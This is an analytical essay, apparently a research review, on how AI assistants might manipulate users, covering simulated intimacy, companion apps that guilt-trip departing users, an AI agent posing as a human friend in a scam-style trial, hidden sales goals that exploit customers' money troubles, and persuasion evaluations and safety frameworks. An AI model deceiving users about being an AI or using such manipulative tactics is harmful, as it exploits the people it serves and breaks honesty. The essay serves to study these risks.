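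The participants in these studies had no past with the "human". An unknown journalist can't remind Maya of a loan or be hurt if she ignores the message, so the small and inconsistent effects of a human label are weak evidence of how much a known person's name would add. The Indiana students responded far more often when the sender's name was a friend's than when it was a stranger's, although both senders seemed to be human.

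A model posing as a friend also has to give up part of what makes it persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a chatbot's advantage over human persuaders depends on long, fast replies. Maya's sister doesn't send 300-word replies about fund fees, so a model imitating her would give itself away if it did. It would have to rely on messages of a line or two and on what the sister means to Maya.

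If Maya doubted such a message, she might ask her assistant whether it was genuine. An assistant that knows how her sister writes could lower p by warning her when the impostor is an outsider. But if the assistant or the company behind it sent the message, she would be asking the impostor to check its own message.

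## Bonds between the user and the assistant

A fake message from Maya's sister works only while Maya believes it, whereas an assistant that befriends Maya in its own name doesn't need to hide who it is. Simulated intimacy is when an AI behaves as a friend, confidant or partner, either in its own name or under an invented identity. The AI's influence would have to build up in stages: Maya talks to the assistant often, they exchange personal details, she starts to feel close to it, she trusts it, and eventually she does something because it asked.

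Psychology offers some support for the last stage. El-Sayed and colleagues cite Robert Cialdini's observation that people agree more readily to requests from someone they like. But each link between stages needs its own evidence, and the overall effect can be small even if every link is real. Suppose a rise of one standard deviation at any stage raises the next stage by 0.3 standard deviations, and the stages affect each other in no other way. Over four links, one standard deviation more contact would raise compliance by only 0.3⁴, or about 0.008, standard deviations. Months of daily use might increase contact by much more than one standard deviation, and some earlier stages may affect compliance directly. Still, proof that people grow fond of a chatbot doesn't show that they will do what it asks.

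### How closeness forms

Contact alone seems to make people feel somewhat closer to a chatbot. In the five-day trial by Akbulut and colleagues, people felt closer to the chatbot over time whether or not it remembered them. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025), a longitudinal study, also suggests that companionship may deepen as people keep interacting with an AI, even when they disclose little.

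*AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) tested disclosure more directly. In the study, 492 German students took turns answering questions with an unseen partner for about 15 minutes. The partner's answers, written in advance, came either from real students or from fictional students invented by PaLM 2, an older Google model. Participants then rated closeness on a nine-step scale of overlapping circles.

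When all participants believed their partner was human and the questions were personal, the AI's characters scored 4.48 for closeness and the real students scored 3.85. The AI's answers contained more words about the self, emotions and other people, and participants felt closer to partners who used more of these words (a correlation of 0.24). How much participants disclosed about themselves had no reliable link to closeness, so disclosure may not need to be mutual. The comparison used only six real students and six invented ones, and a different set might have changed the result.

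Other participants knew or believed that their partner was an AI. They felt less close to it than people who believed they had a human partner, but their closeness still rose by about one step during the conversation. An assistant can therefore gain some closeness without hiding that it is an AI.

### A month of daily conversations

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes a much longer trial by researchers at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute. Of the 2,028 UK adults who enrolled, 1,996 talked to a chatbot at least once. Participants were meant to talk to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

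The researchers controlled the chatbot's warmth with a steering vector, a set of numbers added to a model's internal calculations while it writes. Adding the vector made Llama 3.1 more likely to joke, claim to have feelings and show interest in the user as a friend would, while subtracting it made the model formal and distant. Each participant used the chatbot at one of five warmth settings. The researchers also randomized whether people discussed personal matters or UK policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations.

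| Rating, from 0 to 100 | Warm models' lead over cold ones (points) | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | 7.4 | The lead shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| How helpful it was | 0.2 (could be chance) | Stable |
| Feeling connected and understood | 10.3 | Fell by 1.7 points a week overall, and faster with warm models |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | 6.0 | Rose by 1.9 points a week overall, and faster with warm models |
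| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | 5.8 | Measured only at the start and end |

Kirk and colleagues explain this pattern by distinguishing liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to have it again. The two usually go together, but someone can keep checking a phone without enjoying it. As a chatbot's jokes and sympathy lose their novelty, each conversation gives less pleasure, but by then the conversation may be part of the person's day, and they notice when it stops. Human friendships also lose their novelty, but friends usually come to understand each other better, whereas these participants felt less understood as the month went on.

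The evidence for growing attachment has some weaknesses. Most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when people were about to lose the chatbot, so it may reflect the approaching end more than a bond that grew all month. Kirk and colleagues also classified 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency because they liked the chatbot less over time but became sadder to leave it. However, 68% became sadder and 41% liked it less, so about 28% would have shown both changes if the two were unrelated. The more informative evidence is the randomized comparison, in which about one more person showed this pattern for every 23 who got a warm model instead of a cold one, and for every 11 who discussed personal matters with a warm model instead of policy with a cold one.

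At the end, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to the chatbot or finish immediately. Saying goodbye took extra time for no extra pay, and 44% chose to do it. In a separate study with only one conversation, the odds of a goodbye were about half as high, which implies a rate of roughly 28%, but the researchers had not randomly assigned people between the two studies. Warm models did not get more goodbyes than cold ones on average, because the coldest model also got many. Some participants may have said goodbye just to be polite.

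*A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads* (2026) argues for a stricter standard, under which a person is attached only if they turn to the partner for comfort when distressed and treat it as a secure base from which to explore. Sadness at the end of a study doesn't show that a person does either.

Engagement and attachment peaked at a moderate warmth setting of 0.5, while the warmest setting, 1.0, put people off. The researchers estimated that the median model released in 2025 already behaved like a setting of 0.28. Using a warm model for a month had no detectable effect on participants' emotional or social health.

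In the trial, the chatbot's memory of past conversations did little to increase most measures of attachment. But people who discussed personal matters became more comfortable confiding in the chatbot, and their lead over the policy group on this measure grew from 4 points to 9 in four weeks. This suggests that an assistant's knowledge of Maya's relationships may do little to make her fond of it, but that she would reveal a lot about them if she confided in it every day.

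### Seven days with an invented friend

Criminals already rely on simulated intimacy in romance-baiting scams, in which a stranger befriends someone over weeks or months and then steers them to a fake investment platform. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 145 people who had worked in these operations, many of them trafficking victims. In one division of about 300 staff, 87% worked on making contact and building trust. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onward reported using ChatGPT in their daily work, mainly to translate, polish and draft messages. Senior staff still handled the final stage, when the victim sends money.

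The researchers then tested whether an AI could build trust on its own. They told volunteers that the study was about how people form relationships online. Each volunteer exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners for seven days, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. One partner was a university employee with six hours of training. The other was an AI agent that used Claude 3.7 Sonnet for conversation, and the volunteers did not know it was an AI. Both partners followed an agenda drawn from scammers' playbooks but kept the conversations platonic. The agent sent its texts in short bursts with delays and occasional typos, and it wrote first if a chat went quiet.

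Of the 32 people who enrolled, 10 withdrew, leaving 22 for the analysis. In an exit survey, they rated each partner on three established scales, which covered trust in a particular person, trust in online communication, and felt connection. The AI scored higher on average across the scales (P = 0.007), and also on emotional trust (P = 0.004) and connection (P = 0.020). It scored higher on reliability and online trust too, but those differences could have been due to chance.

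On the seventh day, each partner tried to persuade the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of the volunteers (about 10 people) and the human persuaded 18% (about 4). Gressel and colleagues call the AI's rate significantly higher but report no test of the difference. Because the same people received both requests, a test depends on how many agreed to only one. If all four who installed the human's app also installed the AI's, an exact test gives P = 0.03. If just one of the four refused the AI, P rises to 0.07.

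The human also recommended a puzzle app and the AI a productivity app, with different pretexts, and some volunteers may simply have found the productivity app more useful. The AI had far more contact with the volunteers too, since they sent it 70% to 80% of their messages. Most importantly, nobody received the request on the first day, so the trial can't show that a week of friendship raised compliance. The AI might have persuaded just as many people then.

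The trial was small and its request harmless partly to protect participants. An ethics board approved the deception, and the researchers screened volunteers for severe distress. They allowed only text, with no links or media. Software monitored for signs of distress, and staff reviewed the chats twice a day. Afterwards the researchers disclosed that they had used an AI, and one volunteer wrote, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real." The researchers also offered to delete people's data.

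Safeguards in commercial AI products did much less. Gressel and colleagues gave three leading models of the time the agent's instructions and asked them in 300 sessions whether they were AIs, and the models never admitted it. Three content filters also failed to correctly identify any of 250 simulated romance-baiting conversations, although one of them caught 98% of simulated tax scams. The filters look for harmful messages, so they can miss the friendly ones scammers send to build trust.

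### When users try to leave

Companion apps offer AI characters as friends or romantic partners, and many earn more when people stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how six popular apps respond when a user says goodbye. In each of 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a character and then said it was leaving.

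In five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies used guilt, fear of missing out or a similar tactic. The rates were 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, a wellness app called Flourish, used none of these tactics, and including it would lower the average to 31%. The most common tactic, in about a third of the manipulative replies, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. The audit can't show whether the companies designed these replies or the models learned to write them in training.

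De Freitas and colleagues measured the effects by having 1,161 American adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion gave one of six replies, and people could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate study, 1,137 people read a short exchange ending with one of these replies, with the neutral reply worded more plainly, and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

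| Reply to the goodbye | Average time stayed (seconds) | Messages sent | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm, in role-play | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Complains that it never got an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Says it exists only for the user | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

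The paper says these tactics increase engagement by "up to 14×", which must refer to messages, since the time people stayed rose about sixfold at most. Even the most effective reply kept people chatting for less than a minute and a half longer, and the study didn't measure whether they came back the next day. Among 250 people who kept writing after a manipulative reply, 75% repeated that they were leaving.

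The researchers attribute the additional engagement to curiosity and anger, not to enjoyment or guilt. The guilt-laden "I exist solely for you" had the smallest effect, possibly because people feel little guilt towards a character they met 15 minutes ago. They might respond differently to a companion of two years.

In another experiment, with 1,160 people, De Freitas and colleagues retested the "one more thing" reply after either five or 15 minutes of chat. It worked again, and equally well after both. This confirms the original finding, but no independent team appears to have replicated it. The experiment also shows that the tactic can work without a bond, though ten more minutes of chat is a poor test of what a bond could add.

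### Whether closeness makes people comply

No published study appears to have randomized how close people feel to an AI and then reported the effect on their beliefs or on anything that costs them money. In the closest one, a trial by Kirk and colleagues, participants talked with the chatbot every week about a moral dilemma and about giving part of a £5 bonus to charity. The researchers left the results of these conversations for a separate paper, which does not seem to have appeared yet. Even those results may be hard to interpret, because the steering vector also made the model more sycophantic. If warmer models raise more money, the cause could be their agreement with users rather than closeness. Sycophancy scores rose from 37% to 89% between the coldest and warmest settings the researchers tested, though those settings covered a slightly wider range than the ones used in the trial.

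Kleinert and colleagues also planned to measure trust with a game played for real money. But 47% of participants sent their partner the maximum amount, which left too little variation to compare the groups, and the researchers dropped the measure.

Weaker evidence comes from *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026), in which people decided how much to donate after talking to a chatbot. Each additional point of felt closeness was associated with €1.00 more in donations, and each additional point of trust with €0.97 more. But closeness and trust were not randomized, so the association could arise because generous people feel closer to everyone, including chatbots.

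People can also prefer an adviser without following its advice. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants discussed how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. They preferred the AI's advice to a person's, but neither changed how much they decided to give. The AI had no instruction to argue for a larger or smaller donation, so this is weak evidence about what an AI trying to persuade people could do.

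Maya might likewise bring more decisions to a flattering assistant without being easier to persuade on any one of them. In a three-week trial with 1,364 people, reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), participants were almost as inclined to seek advice from a sycophantic AI as from friends and family. The gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale than with a neutral AI, and feeling understood seemed to explain much of the difference. But *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of spoken conversations, found no support for the idea that sycophancy is a main tool of persuasion.

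Compliance does not require closeness. Hackenburg and colleagues increased real charitable donations with a single conversation between strangers. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that conversations with AI got people to sign real petitions and give money. Across those experiments, which drew 17,950 responses, the AI's effects on attitudes showed no sign of a correlation with its effects on behavior. If changes in opinion don't predict what people do, trust ratings are an even less reliable substitute for measuring compliance.

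Following people for longer won't by itself show whether trust in a chatbot leads to persuasion, or the reverse. *Talk2AI* (2026) includes measures of both for 770 Italian adults who discussed one topic with a chatbot in four weekly sessions. The researchers randomized which model people talked to, not how much they trusted it, so the data can only show whether trust and persuasion rise together.

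A sales motive might make users trust an assistant less. De Freitas and colleagues draw on the persuasion knowledge model from consumer research, which holds that people become skeptical once they recognize that someone is trying to influence them for gain. Their results partly fit the model. The intention to quit rose from 46 to 70 or more after the neediest and most coercive replies, and the sense of being manipulated statistically explained much of the rise. But participants were judging an imaginary app designed to hold their attention. The study didn't measure trust directly or test what happens when users learn that an assistant they confide in earns a commission.

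Skepticism about selling doesn't necessarily stop a sale, either. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), about 2,000 people each chose a book. If they had chosen at random, 20% would have picked a sponsored one. Between 22% and 61% did, depending on how the study promoted those books. These figures measure only what people chose, so some buyers may have trusted the seller less afterwards.

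People recognized the "one more thing" reply as more manipulative than a neutral farewell, but it made them no more inclined to quit the app. A company that selected the replies that kept users chatting longest without driving them away would therefore end up using that one.

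## What current AI persuasion evaluations test

Developers and outside researchers run evaluations to learn how well a model can change people's minds and how readily it tries. To design one for Maya's assistant, they would have to choose whether it tries to persuade Maya herself, a paid stranger or another model playing her. They would also have to decide what the assistant knows about that person, who it appears to be and how long the two stay in contact. Finally, they would need an outcome to measure, such as a rating, a purchase or a count of manipulative replies, and a baseline to compare it with.

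*It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) sorts existing evaluations mainly by who listens to the model and who judges its persuasiveness. In the most realistic ones, a person discusses their own views with the model and then reports whether those views have changed. These are expensive, and many harmful topics would be unethical to test this way. In cheaper versions, people or models judge messages written for somebody else. The cheapest use models as both listener and judge. For example, in OpenAI's MakeMePay, one model tries to get another to give it money.

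### Google DeepMind's study of harmful manipulation

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut et al.) tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in nine experiments, covering public policy, finance and health in the UK, the US and India.

The finance task resembles Maya's decision. Participants believed they were trying out an investment platform. They divided an imaginary $1,000 (or a similar sum in local currency) between a steady fund and a riskier one, learned more about the funds, and then divided the money again. About a third, chosen at random, learned by reading cards whose arguments favored one fund. The others discussed the funds with Gemini for at least five exchanges.

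The researchers always gave Gemini a hidden goal of promoting one of the funds. In half of the conversations, they also instructed it not to deceive the participant or invent information, which they call non-explicit steering. In the other half, they instructed it to use specific manipulative tactics, which they call explicit steering. The policy and health tasks followed the same plan, with people rating a government proposal in the policy task and choosing between two food supplements in the health task.

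Participants then had a chance to act. In the finance task, they could ask to see a financial adviser and could invest a bonus of about $1. In the policy task, they could sign a petition and donate part of a $3 bonus to a campaign group. In the health task, they could consult an adviser and trade some of their bonus for a trial of the supplement. The researchers had invented the funds, campaign groups and supplements, and told participants so at the end.

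The table gives the share of people in each group with each outcome, calculated from the paper's counts. A view counts as strengthened if it moved at least halfway to the end of the scale the person already leaned towards. It counts as reversed if it crossed the midpoint to the side Gemini or the cards favored.

| Task and outcome | Cards (%) | Non-explicit steering (%) | Explicit steering (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
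| Policy: view strengthened | 47 | 55 | 56 |
| Policy: view reversed | 31 | 46 | 49 |
| Policy: signed a petition | 34 | 39 | 40 |
| Policy: donated | 12 | 15 | 15 |
| Finance: view strengthened | 17 | 42 | 49 |
| Finance: view reversed | 35 | 62 | 65 |
| Finance: asked for an adviser | 17 | 19 | 20 |
| Finance: invested the bonus | 52 | 60 | 62 |
| Health: view strengthened | 58 | 50 | 59 |
| Health: view reversed | 46 | 41 | 55 |
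| Health: asked for an adviser | 20 | 21 | 21 |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10 | 10 | 11 |

Gemini's largest lead over the cards was in finance. Explicit steering raised the share of people with a strengthened view from 17% to 49% (odds ratio 4.76, 95% confidence interval 3.65 to 6.21).

Differences between the cards explain part of the gap between finance and health. With explicit steering, Gemini strengthened more people's views in health (59%) than in finance (49%), but the health cards alone did nearly as well. Those cards were written as reviews by other users, and Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may have found these more appealing than the analysts' opinions on the finance cards. All the cards were one-sided, so the study measures how much Gemini adds to a written sales pitch. Gemini's effect could be larger when compared with no message.

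Gemini changed behavior less than it changed stated views. The clearest effect on behavior was in finance, where 62% of people invested their bonus after explicit steering, compared with 52% after reading the cards. But they invested it in whatever allocation they had chosen, so some may have become more willing to invest without favoring the fund Gemini promoted. The increase in donations could be due to chance, and neither health action became detectably more common.

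Participants in India also differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, so test results from British or American users may be a poor guide to users elsewhere.

### Why more manipulation did not reliably persuade more people

Akbulut and colleagues also measured propensity. They used a language model to search Gemini's replies in the policy task for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear and guilt, false urgency and pressure to conform. At least one cue appeared in 8.8% of replies under non-explicit steering and 30.3% under explicit steering.

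One version of Gemini used the cues more than three times as often as the other but was hardly more persuasive. The share of people who reversed their view on a policy was 49% with that version and 46% with the other, and the share who donated was the same. Neither of the other policy outcomes differed significantly. A developer that counted only manipulative replies would have considered the first version far more dangerous.

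In the other domains, explicit steering sometimes did help, strengthening more views in finance and reversing more in health. The researchers did not count cues there, so the reason is unclear. The explicitly steered version may have used more manipulative tactics, or it may have done better because it was not told to avoid deception.

Results varied by cue. People were less likely to move towards Gemini's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely when it disparaged a group of people or cast doubt on sources such as the news media. These are correlations, and Gemini might have appealed to fear mainly with people who were already resisting. The researchers also tested many combinations without correcting for the chance that some would look significant by luck.

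The counts are uncertain. On clear examples, the judging model's judgments matched those of experts 95% of the time. On a harder set of replies that an earlier judge had flagged, they matched those of ordinary human raters only 57% of the time. The experts agreed somewhat more with the model than with those raters, but not much with either. Maya's reminder about her sister's opinion would be a similarly hard case.

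### Advisers with hidden aims

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), Sabour, Liu and colleagues gave the AI more information about the people it advised. Each of the 233 participants worked through three imaginary problems. Some chose products, such as a fitness tracker, while others responded to emotional difficulties, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each problem had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated all four before and after a conversation of at least ten turns with GPT-4o.

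One version of GPT-4o was designed to help the participant. A second had a hidden aim and earned 100 points for steering the participant to one particular harmful option, 50 for either of the other harmful ones, and nothing for the good one. A third had the same aim and a list of psychological tactics.

All three versions received the imaginary problem, its options, and the participant's scores on a ten-question test of the Big Five personality traits. The researchers had also surveyed participants' self-esteem and social support, but the personality scores are the only survey results they mention giving the assistants. Because the helpful version also had the scores, the experiment can't show whether knowing someone's personality made manipulation more effective. The assistants also learned nothing about a participant's actual friends, since the friend in the conflict was imaginary.

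Sabour and colleagues report that the odds of participants shifting towards harmful options were 5.24 to 7.96 times higher with the manipulative versions than with the helpful one. In the emotional problems, participants switched to a harmful option in about 42% of cases with either manipulative version and 13% with the helpful one. The list of tactics made little difference, which fits the DeepMind finding that more manipulation doesn't necessarily persuade people more.

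The gap is larger than it would be against no adviser at all, because the baseline was a helpful version that actively guided people to the good option. The choices also had no consequences, and people may take less care with an imaginary purchase than with their own money. But most participants noticed nothing wrong. In the financial problems, 87% of those who talked to the second version found it helpful, and only 13% mentioned signs of an ulterior motive.

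### Will the model try?

The Attempt to Persuade Eval (APE), which Kowal and colleagues introduced in 2025, measures only whether a model tries to persuade. It covers 600 claims, from harmless opinions to calls for terrorism and torture. The model is told to persuade a user of one claim over three rounds of conversation. GPT-4o plays the user, who starts out disagreeing, and also judges whether each of the model's messages is an attempt to persuade. Its judgments matched the majority of three human raters on 84% of a sample chosen to include difficult cases.

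The test exposed a gap in the models' safeguards. GPT-4o refused to help with any of 100 plainly harmful acts, but when told to persuade somebody else to commit them, it tried in 59 cases.

APE's judge can tell whether a model is attempting to persuade, but it can't measure how strong the attempt is. When Kowal and colleagues had models persuade at randomly chosen strengths on a 100-step scale, GPT-4o identified the right step about 2% of the time, little better than guessing. APE therefore reports how often a model tries to persuade, and it doesn't measure whether the model would succeed.

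A February 2026 update by Kowal, Timm and colleagues, *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, tested newer models. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 tried to persuade on fewer than 10% of the plainly harmful claims. Gemini 3 Pro tried on almost all of them, up from 35% for its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Gemini's rate depended heavily on the settings. It fell to 75% when the researchers removed two sentences from the prompt, one that presented the task as research and one that told the model to persuade as if its life depended on it. It was about 90% when the model did little reasoning before replying and about 25% when it did a lot. All three companies have released newer models, so the ranking is out of date, but the reversal at Google shows that a new model can lack safeguards that an older one had.

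Low APE scores are only slightly reassuring for Maya. In the original study, every model argued for harmless opinions, and "this fund is a good investment" is much closer to those opinions than to a call for terrorism.

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, tested a case closer to hers, a company's assistant with an undisclosed sales target. They first asked each of 15 models up to 540 everyday questions with two possible answers, 20 times each, and kept the questions on which the model had a clear preference. Then they told the model to promote the other answer. In one example, an airline customer could take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. The model had recommended the refund all 20 times, but when told to promote the voucher, it wrote, "Considering how tight things are right now," and recommended the voucher.

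The customer in that example had said that money was extremely tight. Jiang and colleagues paired each such message with one in which the customer said the opposite, such as that money was not an issue. They then measured how much more the sales goal increased the model's use of the customer's situation as a lever when the customer was vulnerable:

targeting = (rate with goal − rate without goal) for vulnerable customers − (rate with goal − rate without goal) for the others

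Suppose a sales goal raises the rate from 1% to 15% among customers who are short of money and from 1% to 5% among other customers. The targeting effect is 14 − 4, or 10 percentage points. Subtracting the 4-point rise removes the part of the change that would have happened regardless of what the customer disclosed.

Across the nine open models, the goal raised the share of replies promoting the chosen option from 13.9% to 54.1%. The targeting effect was 10.4 points for customers short of money and 6.7 points for anxious customers. One newer commercial model, GPT-6.1-sol, promoted the company's option in at most 2.1% of replies, so this behavior isn't inevitable.

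Some customers said, "I have nobody in my life to talk this through with." The open models did not target them more than customers who had family and friends to consult. That quote is the closest the test comes to giving a model knowledge of a customer's relationships, and it reveals much less than an assistant could learn from Maya's messages. The study also has no human participants, so it can't show whether using a customer's money troubles against them makes them more likely to accept a bad offer.

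### When a model plays the user

Simulated users let researchers test thousands of conversations without manipulating anyone. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,000 multi-turn scenarios to check models for 15 manipulation strategies. In these tests, DeepSeek-V3.2 changed its tactics considerably in response to both harmful and harmless changes to its instructions. A result obtained with one set of instructions may therefore not apply to another company's product that uses the same model with different instructions.

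The simulated user can change the result too. Akbulut and colleagues repeated their policy conversations with a model playing the participant. Under explicit steering, 64.5% of Gemini's replies to simulated participants contained a manipulative cue, compared with 30.3% of its replies to real people. Under non-explicit steering, the figures were 22.3% and 8.8%. The researchers think the difference probably came from how the simulated participants conversed. In APE, GPT-4o refused 28% of the plainly harmful requests when another copy of GPT-4o played the user, but 19% when Gemini 2.5 Pro did.

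Customer-service tests have the same problem. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) kept the assistant the same in 375 business tasks and changed only the model that played the customer. The assistant's average score changed by 15.2 points. The most common fault was that simulated customers gave information before the assistant had asked for it. This had little effect on the scores in those tasks, but it would matter in a test of manipulation, because if a simulated Maya mentioned her debt in her first message, the assistant would not have to find out about it.

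Models are also only moderately good at predicting how much a conversation will change a real person's beliefs. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), people talked with models that had hidden incentives, and other models predicted how much each person's beliefs would change. The predictions correlated with the actual changes at about 0.3 to 0.5, so they accounted for roughly 9% to 25% of the variation between people. The models also misjudged the size of the changes in a consistent direction. Simulations are therefore more useful for finding out what a model will attempt than for finding out how well the attempt would work.

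### What developers and European rules require

Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, its policy for managing severe risks, in September 2025. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quoted the original definition, which covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts." The latest version of the framework that Google DeepMind lists is from April 2026.

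Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google DeepMind tests whether a new model is approaching a "Critical Capability Level", at which it could contribute to severe harm. A model that reaches the level for manipulation needs safeguards that make the remaining risk acceptable before the company releases it. The 2026 version introduced lower "Tracked Capability Levels" for some risks, but not for manipulation. In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) calls the manipulation level "exploratory" and says that DeepMind will next study audio, video, images and models that can act on a user's behalf.

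The framework treats manipulation as misuse, which it defines as threat actors using a model to cause harm. This fits a fraudster who gains control of Maya's assistant, but fits less well if the assistant learned to manipulate during training. A separate section on models with unintended aims sets capability levels for stealth, awareness of being tested and AI research, but not for persuasion.

DeepMind applied its manipulation tests to Gemini 3 Pro before the larger study came out. According to Kowal and colleagues' update, the company reported that the model tried to manipulate people more often than earlier models did, but found no evidence that it was more effective. In the same data, the odds that a person would reverse their view were more than twice as high as with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the margins of error were so wide that the test could neither establish an increase nor rule out a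 large one. The larger study, with 10,101 people, doesn't settle this because it tested only Gemini 3 Pro.

OpenAI, by contrast, dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, its counterpart to DeepMind's policy. In the first version, the critical level for persuasion was a model that could "convince almost anyone to take action" on a belief against their interests, according to thezvi's critical commentary, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three categories of capability, not including persuasion. OpenAI said persuasion did not meet the framework's definition of severe harm. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company no longer considered mass manipulation a critical risk.

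OpenAI has since returned to manipulation in a different document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which lists harmful manipulation as one of four kinds of systemic risk, along with cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, lists the same four, so European rules may explain why OpenAI included manipulation again.

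Anthropic published a persuasion study in 2024. Kowal and colleagues class it as unpersonalized, because the people who judged the arguments weren't the people the arguments were written for.

According to Akbulut and colleagues, the AI Act and the Code of Practice both define harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes. Article 5 of the Act covers "subliminal techniques" and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities, subject to a condition of significant harm. This condition makes models hard to test, because researchers can't ethically cause such harm to find out whether a model is capable of it. The DeepMind study put a few dollars at stake instead. A regulator would have to judge from results like these whether the same model could persuade someone to give up their savings.

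### Features of the main evaluations

The table compares the evaluations described here with three earlier experiments on people. "Relationship data" means information about particular people in the participant's life. "Assumed identity" means the AI posed as a human, either a stranger or someone the participant knew.

| Evaluation | Personal data | Relationship data | Multi-day contact | Assumed identity | Behavioral outcome |
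|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akbulut and colleagues, harmful manipulation | No | No | No | No | Yes: petitions, donations, investing a bonus |
| Kowal and colleagues, APE | No, simulated user | No | No | No | No |
| Jiang and colleagues | One disclosed circumstance, scripted customer | Only whether the customer has anyone to consult | No | No | No |
| Sabour and colleagues | Personality scores | No | No | No | No, imaginary choices |
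| Salvi and colleagues, debates with GPT-4 | Six demographic and political facts | No | No | Participants not told whether the opponent was an AI | No |
| Akbulut and colleagues, five-day trial | Survey profile or summaries of earlier chats | Only the participant's own account | Five days | No | Use of the chatbot's suggestions, with no attempt to persuade |
| Gressel and colleagues, invented friend | Only what came up in the chats | Only what came up in the chats | Seven days | Yes, an invented stranger | Yes: installing an app |

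## Where current evaluations understate the risk and where they overstate it

A gap in an evaluation matters only if filling it would change the measured effect, and filling some of the gaps in current evaluations would lower it. The lack of relationship data therefore doesn't prove that these evaluations' results are too low.

### Strangers with thin profiles

Tests in which the persuader is a stranger who knows little about the participant probably understate how well an assistant that reads its user's email could manipulate that user. The main evidence comes from experiments with human messengers. In one, putting a friend's name on an email raised the share of Indiana students who gave away a password from 16% to 72%. In another, the effect of Facebook's voting message spread measurably only between close friends.

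Richer user profiles have added little to the measured effects so far. Giving a model facts about the participant raised the effect of a conversation by 0.43 points, and people in a five-day trial felt about as close to a chatbot that remembered them as to one that didn't. But none of those profiles included messages written by other people, such as a participant's sister.

In most tests, the AI also never poses as someone the participant knows. This probably leads the tests to understate mainly the risk of fraud, since a company whose assistant impersonated people could lose users who noticed.

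Most tests allow only one conversation, which may also make their results too low, though this is less certain. An assistant can repeat an argument before its effect has faded. In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later. Suppose a conversation moves Maya by 10 points, 40% of any shift remains after a month, and the assistant tries again every month. Her total shift would approach 10 / (1 − 0.4), or about 17 points, and a test with one conversation would miss two-fifths of it. This assumes that the tenth conversation works as well as the first, which it may not, because Maya would have heard the arguments before.

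### A few people moved a long way

Suppose people rate a fund from 0 to 100, their ratings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 25, and talking to an assistant raises the average rating by 1 point. Everyone's rating might have risen by 1 point, or 2% of people's ratings might have risen by 50 points while the rest stayed the same.

A test that compares averages would need about 9,800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point shift. It would give the same estimate whether everyone shifted by 1 point or a few people shifted by enough to move the average by 1 point. The margin of error would also be almost the same, because the large shifts would raise the standard deviation only from 25 to 26. To tell the two cases apart, researchers would also need to count large individual shifts.

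The cases can have very different consequences. Suppose a person acts once their rating passes a threshold that is higher for drastic steps than for ordinary ones. If we ignore the ends of the scale, the bell curve gives these results.

| | Everyone moves 1 point | 2% of people move 50 points |
|---|---|---|
| Average shift | 1 point | 1 point |
| Additional people who take a step that half would take anyway | 1.6% | 1.0% |
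| Additional people who take a step that about 2% would take anyway | 0.2% | 1.0% |

For an ordinary purchase, a small shift in everyone leads to more sales than a large shift concentrated in a few people, because it persuades those who were already undecided. For something drastic, such as putting all of one's savings into a single fund, the concentrated shift produces about four times as many cases. Among 4 million users, the number TIME gives for Muse, that would be about 38,000 people instead of 9,000.

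Large individual shifts occur. A feature in *Science* opened with a woman whose rating rose from 0 to 84.7, according to Huxiu's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the feature. But journalists choose cases like hers because they are unusual.

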